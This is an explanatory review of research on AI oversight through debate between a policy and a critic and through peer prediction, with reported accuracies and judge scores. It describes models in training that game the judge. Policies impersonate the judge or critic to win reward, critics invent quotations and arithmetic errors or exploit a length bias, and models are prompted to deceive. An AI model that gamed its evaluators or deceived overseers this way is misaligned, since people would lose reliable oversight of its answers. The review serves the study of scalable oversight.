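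With a critic's help, the judge rejected the program. The critic pointed out that the total can never be smaller than 2*n* − 1 and suggested trying *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. A tree with three points has a total of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so a total of 3 is impossible, but the program's check accepted it. The judge had not thought of this case itself, but it could confirm the error with a small sum.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to oversee AI. Many of the early tests gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes this kind of test. A judge answers a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without having read the story. Two debaters who have read it argue for different answers, and they can show the judge passages certified as genuine. The test compares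 debate with consultancy, a stand-in for RLHF in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy in tests like this. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains when they gave weak judges maths, coding and logic problems that the judges could read in full. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer that some of the early gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping it check an argument. They also point out that a consultant who has to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen may be unusually unconvincing, which would make debate look better by comparison.

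These experiments mostly tested whether debate helps the judge reach the right verdict. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also trained the debaters, and reported the first gain in judges' accuracy from doing so. The debaters still had to argue for the answer they were assigned, so the experiment couldn't show whether training makes a model choose better answers.

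### Training the policy and its critic together

Brown-Cohen and Kenton did let the policy choose its answers. Their policy was about as strong as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The task was competition maths. The judge solves 67% of the test problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

Each round of training worked as follows:

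1. The policy reasoned privately and then wrote a solution.
2. The same model, with different instructions, acted as the critic. It read the solution and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The solution earned the share of votes in its favour, and the critique earned the rest. If six of the eight votes backed the solution, it earned 0.75 and the critique earned 0.25.

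Training updated the model in both roles. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

Developers would use only the model's first answer in deployment, since the critic only serves to make the reward more accurate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as those first answers improve.

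They compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, the reward came straight from the answer key, so the results show roughly how well the policy could do with a perfect judge.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the answer key. The policy had learned to write comments in the role of the judge or the critic. About 90% of its answers included such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

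With a critic, the reward rose less, the judge's accuracy held up for much longer and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Before rounding, the figures are 72.63, 74.74 and 77.30. The critic therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45,

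or 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. The formula resembles the one from the weak-to-strong experiments, but the starting point here is the policy trained on the judge alone, where Burns and colleagues used the weak supervisor's own accuracy.

The 45% is uncertain because the top figure comes from a single training run. A top figure one point higher would change the 45% to 37%, and one point lower would change it to 57%. The two-point gain over the judge alone is more certain because it comes from three runs without a critic and four with one.

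Brown-Cohen and Kenton care more that accuracy stayed high, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

#### A still weaker judge

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the policy learned to fool this judge sooner. A critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and a third turn, in which the policy replied to the critique, slowed it further. With that extra turn, the policy nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the ordinary judge and one critique. An extra turn had not helped with the ordinary judge.

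The debates in front of the weakened judge were poor. The critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem. The policy replied with capital letters and accusations against the critic.

Accuracy still improved, and the deterrence condition may explain why. A critic can raise the judge's rejection rate for right answers without lowering *d* − *f*, as long as it raises the rejection rate for wrong answers by at least as much.

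#### Models told to mislead

Most of this training rewards correct answers and doesn't test honesty. One set of runs came closer to testing it, because the researchers instructed the policy to give a wrong final answer. At first the policy obeyed, sometimes mentioning the instruction in its solution. During training it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level with or without a critic. With a critic, the judge again stayed more reliable after the peak.

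In another run with the weakened judge, the critic was also told to mislead. It invented arithmetic errors, the judge believed them, and training did not correct this. The policy's accuracy rose about as much as before.

These results suggest that a reward for correct answers can override a simple instruction to deceive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton call this a mild test, because the models were only prompted to deceive and had no learned habit of it. They don't see training on honesty tasks as the main use of debate. They hope instead that a more accurate reward will keep a model from learning that cheating works, which could otherwise affect its behaviour elsewhere.

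#### The critic that fools the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The policy's accuracy collapsed because the judge rejected nearly every solution, which left the policy little to learn from.

The researchers fixed this by taking points from the critic when it exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. But the limit may not leave the critic enough room to explain a subtle error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think debate training will probably produce a critic that fools the judge unless developers restrict the players in some way.

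The standard prompt told the critic to act as an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but the reward for winning outweighed the instruction, and by the end the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

A separate experiment used the answer key to train only the critic. The critic learned to judge solutions fairly well when it earned points for its own correct verdicts, but it improved only slowly when it earned points for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than it could persuade the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. Debate assumes that the judge can recognize a sound objection, even one it couldn't have found itself, and this judge often seems to have failed to do so.

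Two simpler remedies made matters worse. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better let the policy fool the judge sooner, and making the policy write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on maths at about the same time. By Brown-Cohen and Kenton's account, the policy's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections and the judge's verdicts got worse. The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Wells and colleagues used a Qwen model as the policy, and it could already solve most of their easier problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think this is why the team handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

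### When criticism does not help the judge

Elasky and colleagues measured how well judges mark answers to find out when a critic helps. They did not train any model. Unlike Brown-Cohen and Kenton's critic, theirs can agree with the answer and is not rewarded for winning. A stronger model always wrote both the answer and the critique, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right.

Elasky and colleagues first tested five pairings on programming and logic, then added mathematics when they rewrote their post in June 2026. The table shows each judge's macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that passes every answer therefore scores badly. In consultancy, the model that wrote the answer also defends it.

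| Task | Stronger model / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
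| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues find that debate does better than consultancy in five of the eight pairings. In honesty training, however, the judge would often see only the answer. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, debate clearly raises the score in four pairings, makes almost no difference in three, and lowers the score of the weakest judge on maths. Consultancy did badly on maths because judges agreed too readily after hearing the answer defended, much as justifications made the image judges of Cai and colleagues more lenient.

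In the pairings where debate helped in the original five, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, while false rejections stayed about the same. An honesty penalty needs this kind of improvement, where *d* rises and *f* does not. The gain depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt halved it from 14 points to 7 on programming with the stronger Qwen pair.

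#### Two conditions on the judge and the critic

Elasky and colleagues name two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the answer alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. It isn't enough for models to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true in all five of the original pairings, including the two where debate failed.

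In those two pairings the critics were no better than the judges, and the judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. In a sample of correct verdicts on programming, gpt-oss-20b had done its own checking 82% of the time under consultancy, but only 31% with a full debate and 16% with a single critique.

Elasky and colleagues describe a case from this pairing in which the critic correctly pointed out that the program failed when its input was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks and wrongly listed a special rule for 0 in the program. It then dismissed the objection and accepted the program.

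Even the judges that benefited may have done less checking than it seems. Their scores ended within 3 points of the critic's, and the June post suggests that the judges were probably often just accepting its verdict. In the post's figures, the two Qwen judges and gpt-oss-20b did much worse on questions where the critic was wrong, though these questions were probably also harder.

A judge can do well by copying a critic that is free to agree, but it would do badly by copying one rewarded only for winning, since Brown-Cohen and Kenton's critic objected to nearly everything by the end of training. A commenter on the June post said the set-up sounded more like a grader with extra help than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it isn't adversarial. The gains they reported therefore don't show that these judges would withstand a critic trained to win.

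#### Whether the critic has to learn too

Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique worked as well as a longer exchange when no model was being trained. The research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) tested a case between no training and full training. For each of 28 problems in programming, logic and formal proof, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every combination, and the researchers selected the solutions it scored highest. Stronger selection imitates the pressure of training without changing the model.

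On programming problems, when the judge worked alone, stronger selection made the chosen solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a reply to the critique raised accuracy further on programming and logic but lowered it on formal proofs. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of a typical one made no significant difference overall.

This seems to conflict with Brown-Cohen and Kenton's early runs, in which a critic that did not train alongside the policy was no better than no critic. One possible reason is that Arcadia's method selects answers separately for each problem. In training, a policy can also learn a trick that works on every problem, such as pretending to be the judge, and a fixed critic may fail to counter it. Arcadia's researchers note this limitation, and with 28 problems they couldn't have detected a small benefit from a better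 critic.

Right and wrong answers to a maths problem are also easier to tell apart than honest and dishonest accounts of a long piece of work. In an unfinished project, *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate gave a judge little or no help in spotting deliberately sabotaged AI safety research.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

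A judge that can't follow an argument may still notice that several people's answers fit together. Peer prediction relies on this, because the small model acting as judge only has to estimate how well one answer predicts another. Qiu and colleagues used this method to restore most of a deceptive model's truthfulness.

Suppose two participants are asked which metal is liquid at room temperature, and the second answers mercury. The small model first gives that answer a probability of 0.2. If it sees that the first participant also said mercury, it might raise the probability to 0.5, and the first participant gets a reward of log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If the first participant had said iron and the probability had fallen to 0.1, the reward would be log(0.1/0.2), or about −0.69. The small model doesn't need to know any chemistry, only to judge how one answer affects the probability of another.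 Each participant takes a turn in each role, and its total reward measures how informative its answers were.

In the training experiment, four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000. The researchers ranked the answers by their peer-prediction scores and used DPO to train the model on about 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model that had not been made deceptive, so the method seems better at restoring truthfulness than at improving answers that are already honest.

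#### What the method assumes

Only one participant in four had instructions to deceive, so the honest answers could support one another. But a developer training a model to be honest might sample all the answers from a single policy. If that policy had learned to tell the same lie every time, each copy of the lie would help to predict the others, and the reward would favour the lie. The proof that no participant gains by lying alone doesn't cover this case, which Qiu and colleagues leave for further research.

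A second theorem drops the assumption that all the models start from the same expectations, but it requires large, varied groups of both participants and the small models that do the predicting. The training experiment used four copies of one model and a single predictor, so its success doesn't follow from that theorem.

The small model must give honest probability estimates, and those estimates must improve when it sees a relevant answer. Debate requires much more of a judge, which has to recognize a sound objection. This difference may explain why a model with 135 million parameters was enough. The method needs more computation, however. The researchers estimate that evaluating two models on their questions takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, while an ordinary judge takes 10 to 30 hours to evaluate one.

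Peer prediction also requires the other participants to know something related to the question. If a policy says it ran a set of tests, and no other model saw whether it did, neither a true report nor a false one helps predict what the others will say. The method then gives the policy no reason to be honest about its own actions, however good the small model's estimates are.
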